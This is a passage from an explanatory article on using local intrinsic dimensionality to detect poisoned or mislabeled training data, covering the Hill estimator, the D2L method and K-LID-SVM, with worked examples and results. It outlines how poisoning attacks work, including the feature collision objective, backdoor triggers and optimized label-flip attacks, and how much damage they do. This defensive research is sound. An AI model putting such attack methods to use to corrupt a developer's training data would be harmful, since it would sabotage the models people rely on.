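# Local intrinsic dimensionality as a defense against training-data poisoning and label flipping

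## Poisoned training data, and how local dimension is measured

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) measures how fast the number of neighbors around a data point grows with distance from that point. Where data lie evenly on a line, a sheet or a higher-dimensional surface, LID equals the dimension of that surface. Since 2018 researchers have tried to use LID to defend against data poisoning, in which someone alters or adds training data to make the trained model fail in a way they choose. These defenses estimate LID around each training point, treat unusual values as a sign of tampering, and give the suspect points less weight or remove them.

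Training data are open to attack because developers seldom produce the data themselves. In *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) attribute the problem to open collection, in which programs harvest images and text from anonymous web pages and products such as spam filters learn from whatever people send them. An outsider can leave corrupted material on the web for a crawler to collect, or submit it directly. Crowdsourced labeling is also vulnerable because an organization that buys labels from strangers can rarely check them all.

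### Ways to poison a training set

A supervised learner trains on examples, each with features (the pixels of an image, the word counts of an e-mail) and a label. A label flip changes only the label, as when a spam message enters training marked as legitimate. Feature poisoning changes the features. Attackers can poison the SpamBayes filter, for instance, by sending spam filled with words from ordinary correspondence. The filter learns to associate those words with spam and begins to block legitimate mail, even though every poisoned message is correctly labeled. In regression, the attacker often also alters the response value, which is the number the model is trained to predict.

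Some feature poisoning aims at a neural network's internal representation of its inputs. In the feature collision attack that Goldblum and colleagues describe, the attacker wants one particular image, x_t, to come out in the wrong class. They take an ordinary training image x_b from that class and search for an altered version x that minimizes

‖f(x) − f(x_t)‖² + β‖x − x_b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features that the network extracts from x, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the poison toward the target as the network represents it. The second keeps the poison looking like the image it started from, so a person who checks its label finds nothing wrong.

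A backdoor makes the model misbehave only when an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker, such as a small patch in the corner of a picture. This requires the attacker to tamper with the training data and later add the trigger to an input to the finished model.

Labels can also be wrong by accident, which is usually called label noise. Random errors scatter across the training set, while an attacker who can change only a few points will pick the ones that shift the model most. In *Defending Regression Learners Against Poisoning Attacks*, Weerasinghe, Erfani and colleagues (2020) make a similar point about regression, that classical robust methods cope with noise and outliers but a sophisticated attacker crafts points that resemble normal data. Success against label noise is therefore weak evidence that a defense will work against an attack.

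Attackers also differ in aim. Untargeted attacks lower accuracy across a wide range of inputs, while targeted attacks change the model's behavior on particular inputs or people. For example, Venomave, a targeted attack on speech recognition, makes the system misrecognize a particular person's utterance of a specific digit. Targeted attacks barely change overall test accuracy, so a defense that preserves overall accuracy may not have stopped them.

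The attacker finds the most harmful poison by solving two nested optimization problems. The inner problem is the victim's training run, which fits the model's parameters to the clean data plus the poison. The outer problem is to choose poison that makes the trained model either have the highest average loss on test data or give a chosen wrong answer on a chosen input. The poisoning rate, the fraction of the training set that the attacker controls, limits the damage they can do.

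This calculation requires knowledge of the victim. A white-box attacker knows the training data and the learning algorithm, but not necessarily the defense. Attackers without that knowledge can build a stand-in model and hope that the poison also works on the victim's model. Goldblum and colleagues report that feature collision attacks become brittle when the victim's architecture and training settings are unknown. An adaptive attacker knows the defense and designs the poison with it in mind. A defense that stops a white-box attacker who doesn't know about it can still fail against an adaptive one.

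Once a defender has a suspicion score for each training point, they can filter or weight. Filtering removes the suspects. Weighting keeps every point but multiplies its term in the training loss by a number between 0 and 1. For the regression models of Weerasinghe and colleagues, the learner then minimizes

(1/N) Σ w_i (y_i − h(x_i))² + a penalty on large coefficients

where N is the number of training points, y_i the recorded response, h(x_i) the model's prediction and w_i the weight. A clean point that falls under suspicion keeps some influence this way, but so does a poisoned one. With squared errors the remainder can be considerable: a poisoned point with an error of 10 and a weight of 0.1 adds 0.1 × 10² = 10 to the sum, as much as ten clean points at full weight with errors of 1.

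### From the volume of a ball to the dimension at a point

The dimension that LID measures is different from the number of recorded features. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Intrinsic Dimension* (Levina and Bickel, 2004) analyzed 698 pictures of an artificial face, each 64 by 64 pixels. Each picture has 4,096 coordinates, but only three conditions varied: the lighting and the vertical and horizontal orientation of the face. Levina and Bickel estimated the dimension at 4.3. They had expected a little more than three, because a flat picture does not capture the full shape of a head.

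Distances alone can reveal a dimension of this kind. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by 4, or 2². Doubling the radius of a ball in ordinary space multiplies its volume by 8, or 2³, and in m dimensions the factor is 2^m. Anyone who had forgotten the dimension could recover it from the two volumes. Houle (2015), in *Inlierness, Outlierness, Hubness and Discriminability*, explains how to carry this over to data by counting the points inside each ball in place of its volume. If 10 points lie within distance r of x and 40 lie within 2r, the data around x look two-dimensional, however many features each point has. For any two radii r₁ and r₂ with volumes V₁ and V₂,

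m = ln(V₂/V₁) / ln(r₂/r₁).

Houle, a computer scientist at Japan's National Institute of Informatics, then passed from counts to probabilities. Let F(r) be the probability that a randomly drawn data point lies within distance r of x. Put F in place of volume, compare the radius r with the slightly larger radius (1 + ε)r, and let ε shrink to zero. The formula becomes

LID_F(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r)

where F′ is the derivative of F. The LID of x is the limit of this quantity as r → 0. For data that lie evenly on an m-dimensional surface, F(r) = c·r^m for some constant c, so F′(r) = c·m·r^(m−1) and the ratio equals m at every radius. Real data are less tidy, and their LID need not be a whole number. It can also depend on scale. A line with a little noise around it looks one-dimensional from afar and two-dimensional from close up.

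Nobody knows F for a real data set, so defenders have to estimate LID from the distances they observe. The estimator they generally use comes from Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, in *Estimating Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, a conference paper of 2015. Its basis is extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with unusually small or large observations. Under mild conditions the smallest distances from x follow a power law, so that F(r)/F(r_max) is close to (r/r_max)^LID for radii r up to some small limit r_max. Suppose the k nearest neighbors lie at distances r_1 to r_k, and take the largest of these as r_max. Apart from terms that do not involve LID, the log-likelihood of the observed distances is

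k·log(LID) + LID·Σ log(r_i/r_max).

Setting its derivative to zero and solving gives

LID(x) = −[(1/k) Σ log(r_i/r_max)]^(−1)

with natural logarithms throughout. Statisticians know this as the Hill estimator. Only the ratios r_i/r_max enter it. When the neighbors crowd toward the outer edge of the neighborhood, the ratios are close to 1, their logarithms are close to 0, and the estimate is large.

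Finding the nearest neighbors takes many distance calculations. A training set of 50,000 points contains about 1.25 billion pairs, and when a defender measures LID in a neural network's features, the distances change each time the network updates. Many methods therefore search for neighbors only within a random mini-batch, a small sample of the training points. Splitting the 50,000 points into batches of 100 reduces the number of pairs to about 2.5 million. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, justify this by arguing that a random batch is a sample from the same distribution, so the same formula applies, though its estimates vary more as the batch gets smaller.

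Estimating from a batch also makes the measurement less local. Twenty neighbors in a batch of 100 are the nearest fifth of the batch, and the same radius in the full set would include about 10,000 points. The estimate therefore describes growth at a coarse scale, some way from the limit r → 0. Ma and colleagues require only that the neighbors stay near the point, and in their experiments batches of 100 with k = 20 were enough to distinguish altered inputs from unaltered ones.

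### Two points with four neighbors each

If a point's four nearest neighbors lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The natural logarithms of these ratios are −1.386, −0.693, −0.288 and 0, and their average is −0.592. The estimated local intrinsic dimensionality is the negative reciprocal of that average, about 1.7.

For a point with neighbors at distances 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the ratios are 0.85, 0.9, 0.95 and 1. Their logarithms are −0.163, −0.105, −0.051 and 0, which average −0.080, so the estimated local dimension is about 12.5.

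Two very different situations could produce that second value. The data may fill a dozen or so dimensions around the point. High-dimensional balls hold most of their volume near the surface, and in 12.5 dimensions about half of the points in an evenly filled ball lie in the outermost 5 percent of its radius. Alternatively, the point may stand apart from a cluster, with no neighbor within 3.4 units and then four before the radius has grown by another 18 percent. All five points could lie on one straight line. The formula gives 12.5 in both situations because it does not include direction. For the same reason, estimators of this type can return a value higher than the dimension of the space that contains the data, as *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* (2025) points out.

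A defender who only wants to find odd points may not care which explanation is right. But LID does not measure how isolated a point is. Multiplying all the distances in either example by ten leaves the estimate unchanged, so a point with neighbors at 10, 20, 30 and 40 still has an estimate of 1.7, although it is far more isolated than before. The older outlier scores measure density. One uses the distance to the k-th nearest neighbor, which is 4 for both of the points above, so it cannot separate them. Another, the local outlier factor (LOF), compares the density around a point with the density around its neighbors. Ma and colleagues construct an example in which an altered input and a normal one have the same number of neighbors, the same mean neighbor distance and the same value on a smoothed measure of density, but the LID estimate is 4.36 for the altered input and 1.53 for the normal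 one.

The evidence for a general link between high LID and outliers is mostly experimental. In *Intrinsic Dimensional Outlier Detection in High-Dimensional Data*, von Brünken, Houle and Zimek (2015) proposed an outlier score that uses the intrinsic dimension around a point. Michael Houle, Erich Schubert and Arthur Zimek (2018) examined the correlation between LID and outlierness directly and argued for using LID itself as an outlier measure. The data-mining library ELKI implements their idea as a detector, *Class LID*. In the poisoning literature, *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations* by Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues (2021) cites the 2018 work for the claim that LID indicates how much of an outlier a point is.

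*Dimensionality-Aware Outlier Detection* (Anderberg, Bailey and colleagues, 2024) cites the same work as evidence of a correlation but uses LID differently. Its method compares local densities, much as LOF does, and uses LID to correct the comparison where the dimension varies across the data. On more than 800 synthetic and real data sets, it outperformed LOF, a simplified LOF and the k-th-neighbor distance, with the clearest advantage where LID varied most within a data set. These results are good support for using LID to correct a density score, but they do not establish that a high LID is enough to mark a point as an outlier.

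### How far to trust a single estimate

For large k, Amsaleg and colleagues show that the estimate scatters around the true value with a standard error of about LID/√k. For a given k, the error is therefore a fixed proportion of the value: 50 percent at k = 4, 22 percent at k = 20 and 10 percent at k = 100. Their 95 percent confidence interval runs from LID/(1 + 1.96/√k) to LID/(1 − 1.96/√k). For an estimate of 10, that is about 7 to 18 with 20 neighbors and about 8.4 to 12.4 with 100. The formula breaks down at k = 4, where it gives roughly 0.9 to 85 for the first worked case and 6 to more than 600 for the second. These intervals overlap heavily even though one estimate is seven times the other.

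Small neighborhoods also push the estimate upward. Levina and Bickel show that, under idealized conditions, dividing the sum of logarithms by k − 2 instead of k removes the bias and leaves a variance of LID²/(k − 3). The uncorrected formula therefore overestimates by a factor of k/(k − 2) on average, which is 2 at k = 4 and 1.11 at k = 20. In the first worked case, the distances are evenly spaced, as they would be for points along a straight line, where the true dimension is 1. The uncorrected formula gave 1.7, and the corrected version gives 0.8. In simulations with five-dimensional data, Levina and Bickel found the estimates "unreasonably high" for very small k but near 5 for k as low as 10.

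Using more neighbors reduces the scatter in the estimates, but only up to a point. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) notes that larger neighborhoods start to mix in curvature, changes in density and the edges of the data. In Levina and Bickel's simulations, the estimates fell below the true value at large k, and the shortfall grew with the dimension.

A defense has to classify points individually, and the LID estimate for a single point is noisy. Suppose clean points have a true LID of 10, poisoned points have a true LID of 15, and the defender uses 20 neighbors. The standard errors are then 2.2 and 3.4. If the estimates are independent, a clean point will get a higher estimate than a poisoned one in roughly one pair out of nine. In a set of 10,000 clean points, at least hundreds would get an estimate above 14 by chance, and a filter with its threshold there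 would delete them. Averaging over many points largely cancels these errors, so a plot of mean LID can show a clear gap between poisoned and clean data even when the individual values overlap too much for reliable filtering.

### From altered test inputs to altered training data

Researchers expected LID to expose poisoned data because, in early 2018, Ma and colleagues had used it successfully to detect adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker alters slightly at test time so that a trained network misclassifies them. On their account, normal images lie close to surfaces of low dimension. An attacker who may change every pixel can move an image in any direction the image format allows, and will very probably move it off its surface. The altered image then has neighbors from several surfaces, which together span more dimensions than any one of them, so its LID estimate rises. In their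 experiments, LID estimates were significantly higher for altered images than for normal ones, and the gap widened in the deeper layers of the network. A simple classifier that took LID estimates as input generally outperformed several existing detectors across five attacks and three image data sets, though attackers who knew of such detectors later evaded them. Weerasinghe and colleagues extended this reasoning to training data, arguing that an attacker who changes a training point's features moves it away from the normal data, so its distances to its neighbors should look irregular.

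The analogy is loose because Ma and colleagues assumed a clean training set, so each suspect input had trustworthy neighbors for comparison. In a poisoned training set, some of the neighbors may also be poisoned, and poisoned points that sit close together can make one another look ordinary. Label flips are even harder to detect because they don't change the features, so the LID of the raw input stays the same. A defense against flips has to include the labels in the measurement, either by computing distances separately for each class or by measuring LID in the features of a network trained on those labels.

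## 2018: random label noise and the dimension of a neural network's features

*Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2018) proposed a training method called D2L for data sets in which many labels are wrong by accident. Several of the same researchers had developed the adversarial-example detector earlier that year. Deep networks have enough capacity to fit even completely random labels, so a network trained for long enough on a partly mislabeled data set memorizes the errors and does worse on new data.

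A wrong label doesn't change the image, so Ma and colleagues measured LID in the network's features, where training pulls together images that share a label. They used the output of the second-to-last layer, just before the layer that chooses a class.

### The fall and rise of LID

The researchers trained a 5-layer network on MNIST (handwritten digits) and a 12-layer network on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). They trained each network once with correct labels and once with 40 percent of the labels replaced by wrong ones, drawn at random from the other nine classes. Throughout training, they tracked the average LID estimate of 1,280 test images.

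With correct labels, the average LID fell and then leveled off around when test accuracy peaked. With noisy labels, it fell less and then climbed, while test accuracy rose and then dropped. Ma and colleagues saw similar curves on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, and on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. They call the fall dimensionality compression and the rise dimensionality expansion.

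They explain this by following a single mislabeled image through training. Suppose a photograph of a cat is labeled "dog". Early in training, its features lie among those of other cats. As the network fits the label, it moves the photograph's features toward those of dogs, until most of its neighbors are dogs and it is an outlier among them. The space around it then needs extra dimensions to include it, so LID rises. An attacker puts an adversarial example in much the same position by altering the input rather than through training.

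Ma and colleagues offer this only as a possible explanation, and their curves do not test it. The curves show average LID over test images, which have no wrong labels for the network to memorize. A rise in that average shows that the feature space as a whole has become more complicated. A filter would need mislabeled training points to have higher LID than correctly labeled ones, which the curves do not show.

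Memorization can also be explained without dimension. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) reproduces the two stages in a simple linear model. At first the correctly labeled examples dominate the gradients, which determine how training adjusts the model. Once the model fits those examples, their gradients shrink and the mislabeled examples dominate. If this explanation is right, a rising LID could be a result of memorization rather than a cause.

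### Did the pattern hold up?

The closest replication is *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019), which repeated the D2L measurement on CIFAR-10 with 60 percent noise, again averaging over 1,280 test images. LID fell and then rose under two existing methods for noisy labels, bootstrapping and forward correction. The paper's own method, which penalizes a network for giving different predictions on two randomly altered copies of the same image, produced the lowest LID of the methods compared, although it never measures LID during training. This is good evidence that the pattern is repeatable, but the original paper had already used the same data set and measurement procedure.

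*Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks* (Ansuini, Laio and colleagues, 2019) used a different estimator, which assigns one dimension to a whole set of points. In networks trained on real labels, the last hidden layer had a low dimension, and across 14 image classifiers that dimension had a correlation of 0.94 with test error. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the dimension stayed high. This agrees with the end of the D2L curves, but the paper compared finished networks and did not track the dimension's fall and rise during training.

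*Less is More* (2025) later reported the same fall and rise without any added label noise. It tracked the mean local dimension of BERT, a language model, as the model learned to classify emotions in dialogue. The mean fell from 9.94 to about 7.25 after the first epoch (one pass through the training data), then rose gradually to about 8 while the loss on held-out data increased strongly. A rise can therefore accompany ordinary overfitting, so a defender who sees one cannot conclude that the labels are wrong. Ma and colleagues had also expected dimension to rise eventually if training on clean labels went on too long.

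The order of the stages can also differ. In *Less is More*, the local dimension of small networks trained on modular arithmetic rose first. It then fell in the runs that later solved unseen problems and stayed mostly flat in the runs that only memorized. *Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) found that the dimension of the last-layer features in regression networks fell steadily until training converged, with no later rise. The fall-and-rise pattern is therefore well supported for image classifiers with heavy random label noise, but much less so as a general law of training.

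### How D2L uses the turn

D2L trains normally until LID starts to rise, then relies less on the given labels. After each epoch, it draws 10 random batches of 128 training points, estimates the LID of every point from its 20 nearest neighbors within the batch, and averages the 1,280 estimates into one score. Averaging would cut the standard error from 22 percent for a single point to about 0.6 percent if the estimates were independent, but they share neighbors, so the real error is larger. Estimating LID adds 1 to 2 percent to training time.

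To find the turning point, the algorithm compares the current score with those of the preceding w epochs. It declares a turn when

LID_i − mean(LID_{i−w}, …, LID_{i−1}) > 2 × their standard deviation

where LID_i is the score at epoch i. It then restores the network to its state one epoch earlier and from then on trains toward blended labels,

y* = α_i·y + (1 − α_i)·ŷ

where y is the given label and ŷ is the class that the network currently predicts. The weight on the given label is

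α_i = exp(−(i/T) · LID_i / lowest earlier LID)

where T is the planned number of epochs. Before the turn α is fixed at 1, which leaves the usual cross-entropy loss unchanged. That loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the labeled class.

Suppose training is to last 120 epochs and the window covers five. Over the last five epochs the scores were 10.4, 10.2, 10.0, 10.1 and 10.3, and 10.0 is the lowest so far. Their mean is 10.2 and their standard deviation 0.14, so any score above 10.48 signals a turn. At epoch 40 the score is 10.8. The algorithm goes back to the network of epoch 39 and sets

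α = exp(−(40/120) × 10.8/10.0) = exp(−0.36) ≈ 0.70.

If the network gives the cat labeled "dog" a probability of 0.8 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", the blended target is 0.7 dog and 0.3 cat. The image's loss drops from −ln 0.1 = 2.30 to 0.7 × 2.30 + 0.3 × 0.22 = 1.68, so the wrong label has less influence, though still more weight than the prediction. If LID stayed 8 percent above its minimum, α would fall below one half at about epoch 77, and the prediction would have more weight than the label from then on.

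Most of that decline comes from the rising epoch count. If LID had stayed at its minimum after the turn, α would still have fallen to 0.37 by the last epoch, compared with 0.34 given the 8 percent rise. Unless LID climbs steeply, it mainly determines when the blending begins.

Blending helps only if the network's predictions are better than the labels they replace, and early in training they can be much better. In *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (2026), simple layered networks trained on data with 40 percent label noise predicted the correct class for 96 percent of the mislabeled examples at epoch 5. Memorization began around epochs 10 to 12, but test accuracy had already peaked between epochs 3 and 6. If LID rises only after memorization has begun, a rule that is triggered by the rise and goes back one epoch may take effect somewhat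 late.

### Accuracy on four image collections

Ma and colleagues tested D2L on all four image collections with noise rates of 0, 20, 40 and 60 percent, and repeated each run five times. Apart from plain cross-entropy training, they compared it with two pairs of methods. Forward and backward correction adjust training with a matrix of the rates at which labels of one class turn into another. The two forms of bootstrapping blend the given label with the network's prediction, as D2L does, but without reference to LID. Forward correction was the strongest competitor at every noise rate above zero. The mean test accuracies, in percent, were:

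| Data set | Noise | Cross-entropy | Forward correction | D2L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 99.24 | 99.30 | 99.28 |
| | 20% | 88.02 | 96.45 | 98.84 |
| | 40% | 68.46 | 94.90 | 98.49 |
| | 60% | 45.51 | 82.88 | 94.73 |
| SVHN | 0% | 90.12 | 90.22 | 90.32 |
| | 20% | 79.10 | 85.51 | 87.63 |
| | 40% | 62.92 | 79.09 | 82.68 |
| | 60% | 38.54 | 62.57 | 80.92 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 89.31 | 90.27 | 89.41 |
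| | 20% | 81.52 | 84.61 | 85.13 |
| | 40% | 73.51 | 82.84 | 83.36 |
| | 60% | 67.03 | 72.41 | 72.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 68.20 | 68.54 | 68.60 |
| | 20% | 52.88 | 60.25 | 62.20 |
| | 40% | 42.85 | 51.27 | 52.01 |
| | 60% | 30.09 | 41.22 | 42.27 |

D2L's gains over plain training are large wherever there is noise. Its gains over forward correction are large on both digit datasets, reaching 18 points on SVHN at 60 percent noise, but only about half a point on CIFAR-10, with standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.4. *Dimensionality-Driven Learning with Noisy Labels* claims that D2L beats its competitors at every noise rate and that its lead widens as noise increases. However, forward correction scored higher on clean MNIST and clean CIFAR-10, and D2L's lead over it does not consistently widen with noise on either CIFAR dataset. D2L has the practical advantage of needing no estimate of how the labels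 were corrupted.

Bootstrapping with the predicted class gives the best indication of what D2L's timing adds, because both methods use blended labels of the same form. At 60 percent noise, bootstrapping reached 50.45 percent accuracy on MNIST, against 94.73 for D2L, and 70.57 on CIFAR-10, against 72.84. Waiting before blending evidently matters a great deal on some data. But none of the baselines stops training at the turning point or starts blending at a preset epoch, so the experiments don't show how much of the gain depends on LID.

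A low LID alone does not show that training succeeded either. On CIFAR-10 with 60 percent noise, a network trained with backward correction learned low-dimensional features but reached only 45.42 percent accuracy because it failed to fit the data.

Other methods soon outperformed D2L. On CIFAR-10 with 60 percent noise, Luo and colleagues reported an error rate of 6.42 percent, compared with 27.16 percent for D2L. They used a much stronger network, whose error rate without noise was 3.79 percent, compared with 10.59 percent for D2L's. Even so, the noise raised their method's error rate by less than 3 percentage points and D2L's by more than 16.

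### Random errors, and one number for every point

D2L gives the defender a more accurate model but does not identify which labels are wrong. Every training point gets the same α in a given epoch, and the blended label differs from the given one only where the network's prediction does. This happens with mislabeled images, but also with correctly labeled ones that are hard to classify. Later methods that look for the wrong labels, such as CoLafier and FedCorr, had to use LID differently.

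These experiments also corrupted labels at random, at rates of 20 percent or more. An attacker can choose which labels to flip, but may control far fewer of them, perhaps too few to move an average over the whole training set by two standard deviations. Ma and colleagues cited earlier work to argue that uniform noise is a harder test than errors confined to particular classes, and they left open how such asymmetric noise affects LID.

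Luo and colleagues took the opposite view, that consistent label errors are harder to handle than random ones, and their results support it. They relabeled 40 percent of the images in five CIFAR-10 classes as a similar class, such as cats as dogs and trucks as automobiles, which made about a fifth of all labels wrong. Their method reached 85.62 percent accuracy, compared with 96.13 percent when they replaced a fifth of the labels at random. Random errors partly cancel out, but a network can learn consistent errors like any other pattern. Once the network predicts "dog" for the mislabeled cats, D2L's blended label matches the wrong label and corrects nothing. An attacker who chooses flips to do the most damage, as in the attacks that the support vector machine defenses of 2020 addressed, could exploit the same weakness.

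## 2020–2021: support vector machines under label flips and poisoning

D2L dealt with labels that were wrong by accident. The next defense protected a different kind of model, the support vector machine, against an attacker who chooses the wrong labels. *Defending Distributed Classifiers Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Weerasinghe, Alpcan and colleagues, 2020) proposed K-LID-SVM, which gives less weight to training points whose local dimension looks suspicious. Unlike D2L, it gives each point its own weight. Weerasinghe's doctoral thesis at the University of Melbourne, *Novel Defenses Against Data Poisoning in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2019), describes the same method with a few more plots.

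### Why a flipped label moves the boundary

A support vector machine (SVM) separates two classes, labeled +1 and −1, by a boundary with as wide a gap as possible on either side. It gives each input x a score f(x) = ⟨w, Φ(x)⟩ + b, where Φ maps the input into a space with many dimensions, and the sign of the score is the predicted class. Ideally y_i·f(x_i) is at least 1 for every training point. Real classes overlap, so the soft-margin version lets a point fall short by an amount ξ_i, called its slack, and minimizes

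½‖w‖² + C Σ ξ_i

where C is the price of slack. A large C makes the boundary bend to fit individual points.

The trained score can also be written as a sum over training points,

f(x) = Σ α_i y_i K(x_i, x) + b

where each α_i lies between 0 and C. The kernel K measures how similar two inputs are. Weerasinghe and colleagues used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel, K(x, x′) = exp(−γ‖x − x′‖²), which equals 1 for identical points and falls toward 0 as they move apart, faster for larger γ. The points with α_i above zero are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary.

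A correctly labeled point deep inside its own class has zero slack and an α of zero, so it has no influence on the boundary. If an attacker flips its label, the point lies far on the wrong side. Its slack is then large, and its α tends to rise to the maximum, C, which gives it as much weight in determining the boundary as any point can have.

### Five ways to choose the flips, three ways to move the features

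The tests used five label-flip attacks, each with a limit on the number of flips. The random attack flips points chosen at random. The nearest attack flips the points closest to the boundary of an SVM trained on clean data, and the farfirst attack flips the points farthest from it. The other two attacks come from Xiao and colleagues, who treat the choice of flips as an optimization problem. Their adversarial label flip attack, alfa, searches for the labels that most increase the trained classifier's error. A variant, alfa-tilt, searches for the flips that most change the angle of the boundary, using that change as a stand-in for the error.

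Three more attacks poison the features. The oldest (PA) comes from Biggio, Nelson and Laskov's *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. It moves a training point step by step in the direction that most increases the SVM's error on held-out data. The restrained attack (RA) picks a harmless-looking target for each malicious point and moves the point part of the way toward it. Coordinate greedy (CG) changes one feature at a time to make the point look benign to the classifier while altering it as little as possible.

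The optimized flip attacks assume a white-box attacker who also knows the values of C and γ but does not know that K-LID-SVM is in use. The survey *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (Ramirez, Kim and colleagues, 2021) calls this a gray-box setting and reserves "white-box" for attackers who also know the defense.

Without a defense, flipping 30 percent of the labels with alfa raised the test error by 24 to 40 percentage points, depending on the data set. Alfa-tilt raised it by 27 to 39 points. Farfirst, which needs no search, did about as much damage on most data sets and raised the error by 48 points on one. Random flips added between almost nothing and 18 points. Nearest flips added 1 to 18 points, so an attacker who hides flips near the boundary can do only limited damage.

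### Comparing a point with both classes

Since a flip does not change the LID of the raw features, Weerasinghe and colleagues bring in the labels by computing LID twice for each point. In-class LID uses only neighbors that share the point's label, and out-class LID uses only neighbors with the other label. Cross-class LID is the ratio of the two:

cross-class LID = in-class LID / out-class LID

Flipping a point's label swaps its two groups of neighbors. Before the flip, the point is surrounded by members of its own class at a wide range of distances, so its in-class LID is moderate. The nearest members of the other class are farther away and all at roughly the same distance, which produces a high LID estimate, as in the earlier example of four neighbors at distances 3.4 to 4. After the flip, the distant group counts as the point's own class and the surrounding group as the other. This raises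 the numerator and lowers the denominator, so the ratio increases.

This reasoning requires a gap between the classes. Where they overlap, a point has close neighbors with both labels whether or not its own label was flipped, so the ratio is little help in detecting flips. The argument is vaguer for poisoned features. Weerasinghe and colleagues expect a moved point to be near others with its label but not among them, which should make its neighbor distances unusual. Regression has no classes to compare, so the group's later N-LID divides a point's LID by the LID of its neighbors.

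### What the kernel adds

Many data sets have classes that intertwine in the original features but separate after the mapping Φ. Weerasinghe and colleagues wanted to measure LID in that mapped space. Since the RBF kernel gives only similarities between mapped points, they turned similarity into a distance,

t = 1/K − 1 = exp(γΔ²) − 1

where Δ is the ordinary Euclidean distance. Identical points have t = 0, and t grows without limit as the points move apart. K-LID is the usual LID estimate with t in place of Δ.

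Their theorem relates this to ordinary LID at distance Δ:

LID = [2γΔ²·exp(γΔ²) / (exp(γΔ²) − 1)] × K-LID

The factor in brackets is Δ/t multiplied by the rate at which t changes with Δ, so the theorem follows from the chain rule. At short distances, t is nearly proportional to Δ², so the factor approaches 2 for any γ, and measuring with squared distances halves the dimension. The 2 cancels when in-class K-LID is divided by out-class K-LID, so the kernel would not affect the cross-class ratio if the neighborhoods were small enough.

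The factor does matter at larger distances, rising from about 3.2 where γΔ² = 1 to 6.3 where γΔ² = 3, so K-LID is lowest, relative to LID, for points with distant neighbors. Unlike plain LID, K-LID also changes when every distance is multiplied by the same number, so it contains some information about how isolated a point is.

The theorem also casts doubt on the original motivation. Because t always increases with Δ, each point keeps the same nearest neighbors in the same order. The kernel changes the spacing between them but cannot separate intertwined classes by giving a point different neighbors.

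K-LID nevertheless had a lower average error than plain LID on both data sets in the one comparison the paper reports, which was under alfa. On the Acoustic data set, plain LID could do worse than an SVM with no defense, because the LID values for flipped and unflipped points overlapped so much that nearly every point received the same low weight.

### From K-LID to a weight

The defender needs examples of cross-class K-LID values for both attacked and benign points. The method uses these to estimate two smooth probability densities for each class label, p_f for attacked points and p_n for benign points.

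It uses the densities first to choose γ. For each candidate value, it computes K-LID for the training points and measures how different the two densities are by their Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i)·log(P(i)/Q(i))

which is zero for identical distributions and grows as they differ. The γ with the largest divergence wins. This γ serves only to compute K-LID, and the SVM has its own.

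For each point the method then takes the likelihood ratio

Λ = p_n(K-LID) / p_f(K-LID)

which gives how many times more likely that K-LID value is for a benign point than for an attacked one. The ratio can be enormous where attacked points are rare, so the method caps it and rescales it to lie between 0.1 and 1. Finally it fits a smooth falling curve to the results and reads each point's weight from the curve:

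β = 0.55 − 0.45·tanh(a·K-LID − b)

The constants 0.55 and 0.45 keep the weight between 0.1 and 1. The parameter a sets how steeply the curve falls, and b helps set where it falls. Weerasinghe and colleagues set the minimum weight at 0.1 because a weight of zero would delete the point. They set the maximum at 1 because the densities overlap, so giving extra weight to points that look benign would sometimes strengthen the attack.

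The weighted SVM minimizes

½‖w‖² + C Σ β_i ξ_i

and this lowers the upper limit on each α_i from C to C·β_i.

### One flipped point, from distances to weight

Suppose an attacker flips a point whose four nearest neighbors in its true class lie at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4. Its four nearest neighbors in the other class lie at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4. These are the two sets of distances from the earlier worked examples, and with γ = 0.05 they give:

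| Neighbors | Role after the flip | LID | Kernel distances t | K-LID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4 | in-class | 12.5 | 0.78, 0.91, 1.06, 1.23 | 4.5 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | out-class | 1.7 | 0.05, 0.22, 0.57, 1.23 | 0.7 |

The cross-class K-LID after the flip is 4.49/0.71, or about 6.3. Before the flip it was the reciprocal, 0.16. Plain LID would have given 7.4 after the flip and 0.13 before it, so the kernel slightly narrows the difference here.

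If the fitted curve has a = 1 and b = 3, the flipped point's weight is

β = 0.55 − 0.45·tanh(6.3 − 3) ≈ 0.10

and with its correct label it would have been about 1.00. Say C is 1.47, the value used for MNIST in the experiments, and the point has a slack of 3. Its contribution to the sum that the SVM minimizes drops from 4.41 to about 0.45.

Weights are less predictable for points in the middle of the range. Each LID estimate from 20 neighbors has an error of about 22 percent, and the ratio of two such estimates has an error of about 32 percent if the estimates are independent. A point with a true ratio of 3 should get a weight of 0.55, but its measured ratio could easily be 2 or 4, which would give it a weight of 0.89 or 0.21.

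### Results against label flips

The experiments used six data sets. MNIST, reduced to two classes, had 1,500 training points. The benchmarks Acoustic, Ijcnn1, Seismic and Splice had 500 each, and OMNeT, which came from a simulated radio network, had 364. The sets were small because the optimized attacks take too much computation on larger ones. The share of attacked points ranged from 0 to 30 percent, which Ramirez and colleagues give as the usual upper limit in such studies. The tables report the error averaged over all these rates.

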